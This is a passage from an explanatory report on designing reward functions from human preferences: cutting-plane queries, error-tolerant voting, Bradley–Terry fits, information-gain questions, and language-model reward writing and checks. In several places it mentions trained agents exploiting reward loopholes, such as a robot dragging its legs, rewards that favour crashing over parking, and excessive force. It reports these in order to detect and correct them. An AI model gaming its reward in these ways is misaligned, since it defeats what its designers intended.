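1. Take a central point of the region of weights that fit every answer so far.
2. Build two hypothetical trips that would tie if that point were the true weights.
3. Ask the person which trip is better.
4. Remove the part of the region that disagrees with the answer.

The trips can be hypothetical. Shi and Knox compare the queries to "would you rather" questions, and the software makes up whatever feature totals put the boundary where it is most useful. It can also round the totals to make them easier to read, but it must then use the rounded totals when it rules out weights. Suppose the most useful query is 6.7 minutes against 10 dollars, but the software shows 7 minutes instead. A passenger who values 10 dollars at 6.9 minutes would choose the 7 minutes. If the software recorded that as a preference for 6.7 minutes, it would rule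 out the passenger's true weights.

### Two features and seven questions

Suppose the only features are minutes saved and dollars saved, with weights w₁ and w₂. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so a single angle can describe them, with tangent w₂/w₁, the number of minutes a dollar is worth. At 0 degrees only time matters, at 90 degrees only money matters, and at 45 degrees a dollar is worth one minute.

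For example, a passenger whose true angle is 30 degrees values a dollar at 0.58 minutes. The first question is set at 45 degrees, the centre of the starting range, so the passenger chooses between a trip that is 10 minutes faster and one that is 10 dollars cheaper. Ten dollars are worth only 5.8 minutes to this passenger, so they should choose the faster trip, and that answer rules out every angle above 45 degrees. The next question is set at 22.5 degrees, the centre of the remaining range, and weighs saving 4.1 minutes against saving 10 dollars, and so on. The table shows what happens when this passenger answers every question correctly and when they get the first one wrong.

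| Question | Minutes offered against $10 (all correct) | Choice | Angles left | Minutes offered against $10 (first wrong) | Choice | Angles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | Faster | 0–45 | 10.0 | Cheaper | 45–90 |
| 2 | 4.1 | Cheaper | 22.5–45 | 24.1 | Faster | 45–67.5 |
| 3 | 6.7 | Faster | 22.5–33.8 | 15.0 | Faster | 45–56.3 |
| 4 | 5.3 | Cheaper | 28.1–33.8 | 12.2 | Faster | 45–50.6 |
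| 5 | 6.0 | Faster | 28.1–30.9 | 11.0 | Faster | 45–47.8 |
| 6 | 5.7 | Cheaper | 29.5–30.9 | 10.5 | Faster | 45–46.4 |
| 7 | 5.8 | Faster | 29.5–30.2 | 10.2 | Faster | 45–45.7 |

Seven correct answers shrink the range from 90 degrees to about 0.7, which is precise enough for almost any purpose.

### Finding the centre with more features

With two features, the centre is the midpoint. With more, the remaining region is a solid with many flat faces and several reasonable centres, of which Shi and Knox suggest two. The analytic centre is the point where the product of the distances to all the faces is largest, which keeps it away from every face. The volumetric centre is defined by drawing an ellipsoid around each point, with a shape that depends on how close the faces are, and choosing the point whose ellipsoid has the largest volume.

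Mathematicians call these algorithms cutting-plane methods and know how many cuts the methods need in the worst case. Shi and Knox give the number of queries as O(n log κ), with κ = nR/ε, where n is the number of features, R is the size of the box that contains all the weights at the start, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. The O means "up to a constant factor". If that factor were 1, the logarithm were base 2, and R/ε were 100, three features would need about 25 queries and ten features about 100.

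*An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization* (Jiang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) states that no cutting-plane method can improve on that bound by more than a constant factor, and that the volumetric centre achieves it. For the analytic centre, that paper and *A Faster Cutting Plane Method and its Implications* (2015) both list n log² κ, whereas Shi and Knox list n log κ for both centres. On the same assumptions as before, squaring the logarithm raises the figure for ten features from 100 to about 1,000. These are worst cases, and the analytic centre may do far better in practice. But Shi and Knox recommend the analytic centre for most uses, so their guarantee doesn't cover the version most people would run.

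Choosing a centre doesn't determine the boundary either, because with three or more features, infinitely many boundaries pass through any given point. Shi and Knox don't give a rule for picking one, but market researchers had already solved this problem. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) used the same geometry to infer consumers' preferences from their choices between product descriptions, and tried it with 354 people on the design of an executive education programme. They cut through the analytic centre, at right angles to the longest axis of the region. Suppose the passenger's answers have already fixed the value of a dollar to within a few cents but left the penalty for a hard brake anywhere between 1 and 50 minutes. The designer could halve the region with another question about minutes and dollars and still learn almost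 nothing useful. A cut across the long axis produces a question about hard brakes, where most of the uncertainty remains.

### One wrong answer

In the right half of the table, the passenger misreads the first question and picks the cheaper trip. The six later answers are all correct, but the range still narrows toward 45 degrees, which gives a trade-off rate of 1 instead of 0.58. A car using this rate would take an eight-minute detour to save ten dollars, which this passenger would refuse.

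The first answer removed the true angle, and no later question can bring it back. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) describes the same failure in consumer research, where the estimate can get no closer to the true weights than the border that the wrong answer created. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the software keeps only the rewards that fit every answer, a single false answer permanently excludes the true reward.

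Shi and Knox say their region of weights is guaranteed to be free of conflicts, and they count this as an advantage. The guarantee holds only because of how the software picks its questions. Every boundary passes through the middle of the remaining region, so some of the remaining weights fit whichever answer the person gives. No answer can contradict the earlier ones, so a mistaken answer goes unnoticed. A passenger who answered seven questions by tossing a coin would also finish with a range 0.7 degrees wide, because the width depends on how many questions the person answers, not on whether the answers are right.

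The easiest way to expose the mistake would be to repeat the first question, but Shi and Knox's method doesn't "ask the same (preference) question twice", which they list as a benefit. The one hint in the table is that the passenger chooses the faster trip six times in a row. But someone whose true angle was 45.3 degrees would give the same seven answers without making any mistakes, so the answers alone can't show whether the passenger made one.

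The most damaging mistakes are wrong answers to early questions that should have been easy. With two features and no further errors, the final error is the distance between the true angle and the boundary of the question the person got wrong. People will often get late questions wrong because the options are nearly tied, but those mistakes have little effect on the result. A wrong answer to question 5, for example, would leave this passenger at 30.9 degrees and a rate of 0.60, which is harmless. If a person gets one answer in ten wrong at random, the chance of seven correct answers in a row is 48%, and the chance of 25 is only 7%.

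Xie and colleagues fix the method by collecting answers in batches and keeping any reward that agrees with enough answers in each batch. In a batch of ten with an allowance for 20% errors, a reward has to match at least eight. If no batch contains more mistakes than the allowance, the true reward is always kept.

Applying this rule to the seven questions above, with an allowance for one mistake, keeps the passenger's true angle in the range but leaves the range wider. In the run with the wrong first answer, every angle from 0 to 46.4 degrees now remains, because those below 45 disagree only with that answer. The seven questions have therefore narrowed the range about as much as one would. When all the answers are correct, the remaining range is 28.1 to 30.9 degrees, four times as wide as without the allowance. The designer can now tell the two runs apart, because the range is much wider in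 the run with the mistake.

In Xie and colleagues' simulations, the voting method handled errors much better than a standard method. On a simulated walking task, an agent with the true reward scored 473. With no false answers, the standard method scored 444 and the voting method 459. With 30% false answers, the standard method scored 277 and the voting method 417. But the people giving the answers were also simulated, and the researchers set the allowance to the actual share of false answers in each batch. A real person with a 20% chance of getting each answer wrong would make three or more mistakes in about a third of batches of ten, which is enough to break the guarantee.

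### Giving each answer a probability

The more common approach never removes any weights completely. It treats an answer as evidence that makes some weights more likely and others less so. This requires a formula for how often people choose the better option, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(G_A) / (exp(G_A) + exp(G_B))

Here G_A and G_B are the returns of the two trajectories, and exp is the exponential function. The probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the returns. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's return is higher by 1, 2 or 4, the probability is 73%, 88% or 98%, respectively.

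To fit the weights, the software looks for those that make the person's actual answers most probable. In practice it minimises a loss, which is minus the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

Loss = −Σ log P(chosen option over rejected option)

The passenger preferred trip A to trip B. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the totals were 53 and 56, so A's return is higher by 3, the model gives the passenger's choice a probability of 95%, and the loss is 0.05. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, the difference is 1 and the loss is 0.31. With equal weights, A's return is lower by 1, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Equal weights fit this answer badly but remain possible, since a few answers that favoured them could outweigh it.

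The size of the weights now matters. Doubling them leaves the order of trips unchanged but doubles the differences between returns, so the model predicts that the person will answer more consistently. If some weights fit every answer perfectly, making them larger always lowers the loss, so software has to limit their size. A Bradley–Terry fit also can't correct the mistaken run in the table, because those seven answers agree perfectly with an angle just above 45 degrees, and a fit with no limit on the weights would settle there too. Treating answers as uncertain helps only if later questions can produce answers that conflict with a wrong one.

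Software can choose each question based on how probable each set of weights currently is. It starts with a probability for each set and updates it after each answer using Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the probability that someone with those weights would have given that answer, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Toubia and colleagues used a simpler error model than Bradley–Terry. They assumed that people choose the better option with a fixed probability, however close the options are.

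Suppose that probability is 90%, all angles are equally likely at the start, and the software always asks about the angle with half the probability on each side. After the wrong first answer, the angles below 45 degrees have a probability of 10%. The next three questions are at about 65, 54 and 48 degrees. Each correct answer multiplies the probability of the angles below 45 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so it rises to 18%, 32% and then 58%. The following question is at about 39 degrees, back on the correct side, so three correct answers have undone the mistake without anyone having to notice it.

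Toubia and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated consumers who answered eight questions each. Allowing for errors in the answers, both when choosing the questions and estimating the weights, reduced the average error in the weights by 9–10% for consumers who answered reliably and by 17–19% for those who didn't. They also ran a field study of 2,255 wine drinkers and called the results for the new questions promising. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* likewise reports that plain cutting performs worse when people make many errors.

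### Questions that people can answer

In reward learning, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues introduced volume removal in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Like Shi and Knox's method, it creates new trajectories for each question and tries to eliminate as many candidate weights as possible. Unlike theirs, it works with probabilities and only builds trajectories that the simulated car or robot could actually follow. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, a 2018 follow-up, states the rule for choosing questions in terms of the worst case. For each possible question, the method calculates how much each answer would remove and takes the smaller amount. It then asks the question for which that amount is largest.

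*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) identified a flaw in volume removal. When answers are uncertain, the method rates a question highly if both answers are equally likely. A choice between two identical trajectories meets this condition perfectly, because the person can only guess. Either answer halves the score of every set of weights. This counts as removing half the volume, but the answer provides no information because the relative scores stay the same. The paper proves that no question can be rated higher. Pairs of very similar trajectories are rated nearly as high, and they are hard to judge.

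The remedy is to maximise information gain:

Information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how unsure the software is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be if the weights were w, averaged over the current probabilities of w. Identical trips score 1 − 1 = 0. A question scores 1 − 0 = 1 if it splits the candidate weights in half and a person with weights from either half would find it easy to answer.

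The researchers tested both rules with 15 people on a simulated car and a robot that tosses objects, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each rule in random order. Participants rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks those questions included fewer pairs they reported being unable to tell apart. They also preferred the behaviour produced by the weights learned from the information gain questions. Participants had ranked the features in plain language beforehand, to encourage consistent answers, so people who skip that exercise may do less well. In separate simulations, adding an "About Equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers.

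Bradley–Terry assumes that people find a choice easier the further apart the returns are, which may not always hold. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are unsure both about options that are almost the same and about options that have nothing in common, and it uses a model of answers that allows for both. A slow, cheap and smooth trip may well be hard to compare with a fast, expensive and jerky one, even if one return is much higher. Cutting-plane methods can face the same problem, because a boundary can require people to trade off all the features at once.

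### CRED: changing the surroundings as well as the trips

A question can only separate two sets of weights if they lead to different behaviour. If every route from the restaurant to the customer is paved, comparing a delivery robot's routes can't reveal what the customer thinks about grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the surroundings. It draws sets of weights from its current probabilities, keeps a varied selection, and plans the best trajectory for each. It then finds the pair of these trajectories with the highest information gain. It repeats the process in other imagined settings, for example with grass in place of gravel, and asks about the best pair overall.

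In simulation, CRED's reward estimates had a correlation of more than 0.95 with the true reward after 4 questions for a lunar lander and after 10 for a robot carrying coffee across a table. For the delivery robot, the correlation reached its final value of 0.91 after about 16 questions.

Tung and colleagues also recruited 25 people on a university campus, who used CRED and two other methods and answered six queries per task. One of the other methods chose from random trajectories in random settings. The other used trajectories of a robot that followed the current best estimate of the reward, with some random variation.

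| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and settings | Current best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended reward, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the intended reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's lead was statistically significant except over random trajectories in the coffee task, where a few participants had unusual results with both methods. The researchers suspect that these people didn't follow the instructions.

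The study shows that people can answer CRED's questions and find them fairly easy. It is weaker evidence that six questions can uncover what somebody wants, because the preferences weren't the participants' own. The instructions told them to keep the coffee away from electronics, or to avoid asphalt roads and remember that grass might use more energy. The researchers then scored the answers against exact weights, such as −5 for asphalt and −2 for grass. Participants had no way to know that asphalt was meant to be two and a half times as bad as grass, which may partly explain the lower scores in the delivery task. Six answers to two-way questions can also distinguish at most 64 sets of weights. That may be enough when one concern dominates, as electronics did in the coffee task, but a passenger torn between time, money and comfort will need more questions.

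### What each approach assumes and how many answers it needs

All of these methods assume that the designer has the right features. They differ mainly in what they require of the person who answers.

| | Plain cutting | Cutting with votes | Bradley–Terry with information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about answers | All are correct | Each batch has at most a set share of errors | Errors are random and more common when returns are close |
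| After one wrong answer | The true weights are gone for good | The true weights survive if the allowance is large enough | The true weights become less likely but can recover |
| Result | A region of equally acceptable weights | A wider region | A probability for each set of weights |
| Number of answers | Of order n log κ in the worst case | More, as the allowance grows | No comparable guarantee |

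The bound for plain cutting lets a designer tell the passenger in advance roughly how long the session will take, but it applies only if the passenger never makes a mistake. Information theory gives a rough idea of how many more questions are needed when the passenger makes errors. An answer that is always correct can supply a full bit, enough to halve the range. One that is correct 90% of the time supplies at most 0.53 bits, and one that is correct 80% of the time at most 0.28. The seven questions in the example then become at least 13 on average at 90% accuracy and at least 25 at 80%, however the software chooses them.

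Real tasks can need hundreds of answers. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), predicting preferences with an error of 10% took 958 simulated answers to random questions, 563 to questions chosen for information gain, and 413 to questions aimed at the boundary between preferred and rejected outcomes. With the boundary questions, a linear reward never reached 10% error, while a more flexible model kept improving, so more answers can't make up for a reward of the wrong form.

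*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* describes two ways to reduce the number of comparisons. The first is to start with a demonstration of good behaviour. In simulations, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons without one. The second is to end the session when the best remaining question would take more effort to answer than its information is worth. Both ideas suit non-experts, although some of the people who had to steer the real robot arm by keyboard found it very hard.

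For a passenger weighing three or four features, a sensible compromise is to begin with Shi and Knox's questions, which are quick to compute and easy to explain, and to repeat the early ones, where a mistake does the most harm. The software could ask each of the first three questions three times, spread through the session, and use the majority answer. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, these six extra questions raise the chance that all three cuts are correct from 73% to 92%. Repetition protects only against random mistakes, so a passenger who misunderstands what "dollars saved" includes will probably give the same wrong answer all three times.

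## Can a language model turn a plain description into a reward?

Even with well-chosen comparisons, people still have to write the features as code and answer the questions. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write code from a description in ordinary English. A traffic planner could describe what good traffic looks like and ask a model for the reward function. In tests so far, models have been better at proposing features than at setting weights, and very little of the evidence comes from non-experts.

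### Asking for the whole reward at once

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this shortcut, known as direct prompting, on three simulated tasks:

- setting lockdown rules during a Covid-19 pandemic, over 192 steps
- giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, over 5,760 steps of five minutes (20 days)
- controlling self-driving vehicles on a highway, over 300 steps.

For each task, they took two reward functions from earlier research to represent what a person might want. For the insulin task, one reward prioritizes the patient's health, while the other favors the lowest cost of care, provided the patient survives. A language model, Gemini 3, then had to write a reward function from a short task description and a list of what the simulator records. It couldn't train an agent or watch one act.

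In some runs, the model also received a description of the objectives. The "realistic" descriptions cover what the agent should achieve, what it should avoid and how it should trade these off, in language a nurse or planner might use. For example, if two strategies lead to similar blood glucose, the agent should choose the one that uses less insulin. The "privileged" descriptions add exchange rates, such as 0.4 units of insulin for each step with low blood glucose.

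The researchers compared each result with the true reward using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 if two reward functions rank trajectories identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. More detailed descriptions didn't reliably help. For the health-first insulin reward, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description of the objectives, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with the privileged one. All three scores are poor, and the differences between them mean little because each is an average of only three runs that varied a lot. Direct prompting did much better on a traffic reward that is just the average speed of all vehicles, which leaves no weights to choose once the model is told that only speed matters. It scored 0.67, 0.94 and 1.00 with the same three levels of description.

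### EARS: features from a conversation, weights from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), handles the features and the weights separately. In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder, someone with an interest in the outcome, and another plays a facilitator. They follow a fixed series of prompts, much as a person would follow Keeney's method. They list objectives, drop those that the simulator's variables can't measure, and write each of the rest as a short piece of code. For the pandemic, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the current rules.

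The models also estimate the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach. For example, a feature that lies between 0 and 1 at each step can total at most 192 over the pandemic task.

The second stage picks random totals within these ranges to create imagined trajectories. Many of them could never happen, but comparing them can still reveal how much one feature matters relative to another. The software draws many candidates and asks about the pair whose order is most uncertain under the remaining weights. Suppose the first trajectory's lead over the second ranges from −4 to 6 points, depending on the weights. Either trajectory could be better, so the pair gets a score of 10, the width of that range. If the lead ranges from 1 to 10,000 points, the first trajectory is better under all the weights, so the pair gets a score of 0.

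The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features. For example, a health official might have to choose between fewer critical cases under strict rules and more critical cases under loose ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect these questions to be easier to answer than ones that require people to trade off every feature at once, but they haven't tested this with people.

The table shows the scores for five of the six true rewards when a language model answered the comparisons by consulting the description.

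| What the true reward favours | Direct prompting, realistic | EARS, realistic | Direct prompting, privileged | EARS, privileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, loose and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps and comfort | 0.27 | About 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
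| Traffic: speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The sixth reward adds a penalty for tightening the pandemic rules while infections are low. Direct prompting failed to match it even with the exchange rates.

EARS made the biggest difference on the health-first insulin reward. With the realistic description, it did worse than direct prompting on the traffic reward that combines speed, safe gaps and comfort. The instruction in that description is to "find a sweet spot" between these aims, but the true reward gives unsafe gaps a tenth of the weight of the other two, which can't be inferred from the description. Vague wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because EARS still reached only 0.20 with the privileged description, which includes the weights.

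The score depends heavily on the designed features. When the researchers skipped the first stage in a separate test and built imagined trajectories from the simulator's raw variables, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on the health-first insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the low-cost one. Many of the raw variables had nothing to do with any objective, and the software wasted questions on them.

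Each reward took 1,000 to 2,000 answers, none of them from people. In the test of the designed features, a formula that imitated the true reward generated the answers. The researchers had fitted it to the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring, which probably made the scores too high. The results in the table don't have this problem, because they used the majority of three Gemini answers to each question. But a language model had also written the descriptions, and it had access to the true reward. It is unknown whether a nurse would write descriptions that are as useful.

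Answering 1,000 questions at ten seconds each would take a person almost three hours. The questions might also make little sense to a nurse, who would have to compare 20-day totals for patients who couldn't exist. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend a study with domain experts to test whether people can reason about such cases.

If a model answers the questions instead, the person only has to write the description, but the model fills any gap in it with a guess. Non-experts may do better to let models draft the features and then answer a few dozen of the two-feature questions themselves. Four features have only three independent exchange rates, and finding one took seven correct answers in the earlier example with minutes and dollars.

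### A chat that asks people for their reasons

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a system with real people. Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment is a chat program that helps someone work out what they mean by a word such as "respectful":

1. The program shows the person a few very different trajectories, and the person explains whether the agent behaved respectfully in each.
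2. A language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others. The person replies, and can go back and change the earlier explanations.
3. The program shows a trajectory that the model finds hard to classify, and the person explains that one too.

The model then acts as the reward function. It reads the whole conversation and a text version of a new trajectory, and outputs 1 if the behaviour fits the person's definition and 0 if it doesn't.

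In the first study, 21 people judged an agent that picked apples in a small grid of four orchards, each with its own owner. More than half of them were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning. The nine people in the second study were more familiar with it on average. They decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would harm someone. After the chat, everyone labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of them to test how well the system predicted each person's labels.

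| Method | Respect in the orchard | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so none of the methods was very accurate in the orchard. The chat did best there because people disagreed about what respect meant. Together they used 12 features, and only two people used the same set. One participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each.

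For the driving dilemmas, people could have saved time by skipping the chat. They took about 18 minutes to complete it but about 12 minutes to label 50 dilemmas, so 30 labels would take about seven minutes. A network trained on 30 labels was right 79% of the time when each dilemma was described by a list of 26 numbers, and 67% of the time when it learned from pictures. Blair and colleagues used old language models, so a current model might narrow the gap.

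It is also unclear why the reflective dialogue helped. It may have clarified people's views or simply given the model more text to work with. In interviews, several participants said the program's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the chat, so the program could have become more accurate partly by bringing their views closer to its suggestions.

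The model has the advantage of reading the whole trajectory. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier account of the same studies, lists features such as picking up garbage before apples, or entering a neighbour's orchard only if the neighbour did it first. An ordinary reward function would need extra memory to express these. But the model can only answer 1 or 0, so it can't rank one respectful trajectory above another or reproduce a full preference ordering. Consulting a language model throughout training is also expensive. Blair and colleagues didn't train an agent on any of these rewards.

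### Write, train, watch and rewrite

EARS and the chat program both stop before training, so the person never sees how an agent trained on the reward behaves. Other systems train agents as part of a loop, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) calls iterative reward design. A language model writes one or more candidate rewards, and the software discards any that don't run and trains an agent on each of the rest. A person, a formula or another model evaluates the agents, and the language model uses the results to write better rewards for the next round.

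The loop is useful because first attempts vary so much. When Eureka, one of the best-known systems, wrote eight rewards for a robot that had to press a button, the trained robots' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports cases in a simulated kitchen where only two of eight ordinary rewards trained an agent that could finish the task.

Ma and colleagues used such a loop for Gran Turismo. Their written goal was to win races while following normal motorsport rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions and the software trained agents on five of them. A second model compared every pair of agents using video and driving data, and a Bradley–Terry fit turned its choices into a ranking. One of the researchers then watched the best agent and wrote comments for the next round.

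The researchers repeated the whole process ten times. They called a final agent valid if it spent no more time hitting other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five versions of GT Sophy, Sony's expert-designed agent.

| Version of the system | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
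| Five agents per round, comments from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments mattered, even though they took little time compared with the training. The second model was a fairly good substitute for people when it only had to choose between two agents. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. When it was given only video, its agreement with people fell to 63%.

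The language model was better at finding features than at setting their weights. Ma and colleagues examined 200 of its reward functions, and every one included progress, collisions and leaving the track. When the researchers adjusted the weights to imitate the best reward the system had found, the correlation with that reward rose to nearly 1 on average. This supports the approach in EARS, where models propose features and comparisons set the weights. Adjusting the weights wasn't a complete fix, because in one of two cases where the researchers retrained an agent, it finished higher but collided more.

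A racing fan could probably write comments such as "it cuts corners" or "it pushes other cars off the track". But the person in this study was one of the researchers, and the team had also worked to name and explain the game's variables for the model. Training is another obstacle, because fully training an agent takes about ten days on a powerful processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. During the search, the researchers used only a fifth of the usual training, or two days per agent. Training 20 agents this way still takes 40 days of computing, although the agents in a round can train in parallel.

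### What the loop needs from a person

Systems of this kind differ mainly in how they judge the trained agents, and this determines whether a non-expert could run them.

| System | How it judges agents | Could a non-expert supply this? |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A numerical score for success at the task | Rarely, unless the task already has a score |
| REvolve | People choose between videos and write comments | Probably |
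| Text2Reward, interactive version | A person comments on videos | Probably |
| Gran Turismo system | A model compares agents, and a person comments on the best one | Probably, if they know racing |
| RDA | A model rates images of the agent at work | They need only describe the task |

Eureka's requirement, a score for success, is the hardest to meet. Ma and colleagues point out that writing this score can be as difficult as writing the reward function itself. In the car example, a passenger who could write a formula for a good trip would need little help with the reward.

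All the systems also need someone to set up the simulator and tell the model what the simulator records. A practitioner would usually have to do that, but only once for each simulator. Many people could then use that simulator to express different preferences.

Commenting on a video is easier than writing code, but a comment is most useful if it identifies what went wrong. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), which argues for describing goals in plain language, proposes an experiment to test whether people can do this. Participants would see a goal either as code or in ordinary language, predict how an agent would behave in five new situations, find the cause of a mistake and suggest a correction. The paper predicts that ordinary language will help non-experts most, but it reports no results yet.

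### Simple methods beat elaborate ones

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark, BIRD, that runs different versions of the loop under the same conditions. The researchers compared six published methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Most of the methods could train 40 agents per search, eight in each of five rounds. REvolve did best overall, but the others performed much alike. (In these tests, REvolve used the benchmark's own score instead of people's choices, so its lead isn't evidence that human feedback works better.)

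The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each agent that earned the most from its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- judging rewards by whether the agent completed the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation.

Adding advice about reward design to the prompt made no clear difference, and neither did including the simulator's source code.

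The researchers then started from RDA and tried 24 combinations of simple choices on four tasks. The best, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA. For example, it gives measurements as well as images to the model that judges agents, and it keeps the previous best reward unless a new one beats it. A variant called ERA-S uses the benchmark's own reward to judge agents. ERA-U and ERA-S took the top two places in the overall ranking, even when the researchers left out the tasks they had used for development.

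ERA-U is the more relevant of the two to non-experts because it needs no numerical score while it runs. But the researchers used benchmark scores to design it, and all the tasks involved robots, so it may not do as well at insulin dosing or pandemic rules.

Repeated feedback also made little difference on seven of ten tasks in a test with Eureka, where the researchers generated 16 reward functions either all at once or over several rounds. More rounds helped on the other three tasks, which were harder, so it makes sense to start with one large batch and continue only if none of the agents does well.

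### What a video can and can't reveal

Some preferences are easy to recognise but hard to describe. A robot dog that should trot may instead pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones, because the reward increases with forward movement. Someone with no technical training would notice this immediately. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used a model that analyses video to spot such faults and suggest changes to the reward. On seven movement tasks, ROOT's agents received an average rating of 4.14 out of 5 for matching the description, compared with 3.56 for the best of five other systems.

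Those ratings also came from a model. People saw a modest improvement, preferring ROOT's agents in 51–63% of direct comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

Videos can also fail to show what matters. Two of the BIRD researchers rated how well agents had completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark scores on simple tasks for a robot arm, but only 0.36 on tasks in which a robot cares for a patient. In one of these, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Neither a person nor a model could measure that force from the video, but a nurse would probably know to ask for a limit on it before training began.

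## How can a reward be tested against the ordering and revised?

To test a reward function, a designer can take a few trajectories whose order is already clear, add up the reward for each, and check that the totals follow the same order. This is much faster than training an agent just to film it, which can take days. Videos can also hide faults such as excessive force.

### Checking obvious cases by hand

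Knox and colleagues tested published driving rewards with two trajectories. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer that the car stayed parked, but rewards for progress can easily rank the crash higher. In an example from Knox's slides, a car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point for crashing. It finishes with 3 points, and the parked car with 0.

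One of the seven published rewards that failed this test, by Min and colleagues (2019), gives a car 1 point for each step it drives at 80 km/h and takes away 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at that speed more than offset the penalty for a crash.

The two rewards that passed still allow far too many crashes. One of them, by Isele and colleagues (2018), gives 1 point for reaching the destination and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step. Ignoring the step penalty and counting a parked car as 0, ten successful trips offset one crash, so training would favour driving as long as fewer than one trip in 11 ended in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert such limits into distances so that people can compare them with accident statistics. At this limit, the car completes ten trips and half of another for every crash, which is one collision every 10.5 kilometres if each trip is a kilometre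 long.

A much larger crash penalty might teach a car that still drives badly to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually or starting training from a better policy. The reward function that defines the task shouldn't depend on how well the current agent drives.

The paper lists eight such sanity checks. Four identify definite faults: the wrong order, the wrong tolerance for risk, unsafe shaping, and loopholes that agents learn to exploit. The other four are warning signs: missing features, overlapping features, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task. An incomplete description matters because nobody can calculate a return without knowing when the task ends and whether there is a discount. Of the ten papers examined most closely, only one gave all the details.

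A nurse or a traffic planner could help with the first of these checks by naming pairs of outcomes whose order nobody would dispute, and an engineer could then calculate the returns. Other checks are much harder to do by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no other comprehensive method for validating rewards. It adds that in a setting as complex as traffic, it is impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour.

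### Measuring partial agreement

A single pair gives only a yes or a no. To compare two imperfect reward functions, or to tell whether a change has helped, a designer needs to know how much of the ordering each one matches. Muslimani and colleagues designed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this. It is a version of Kendall's τ, the measure that Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings, with an adjustment for ties:

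TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

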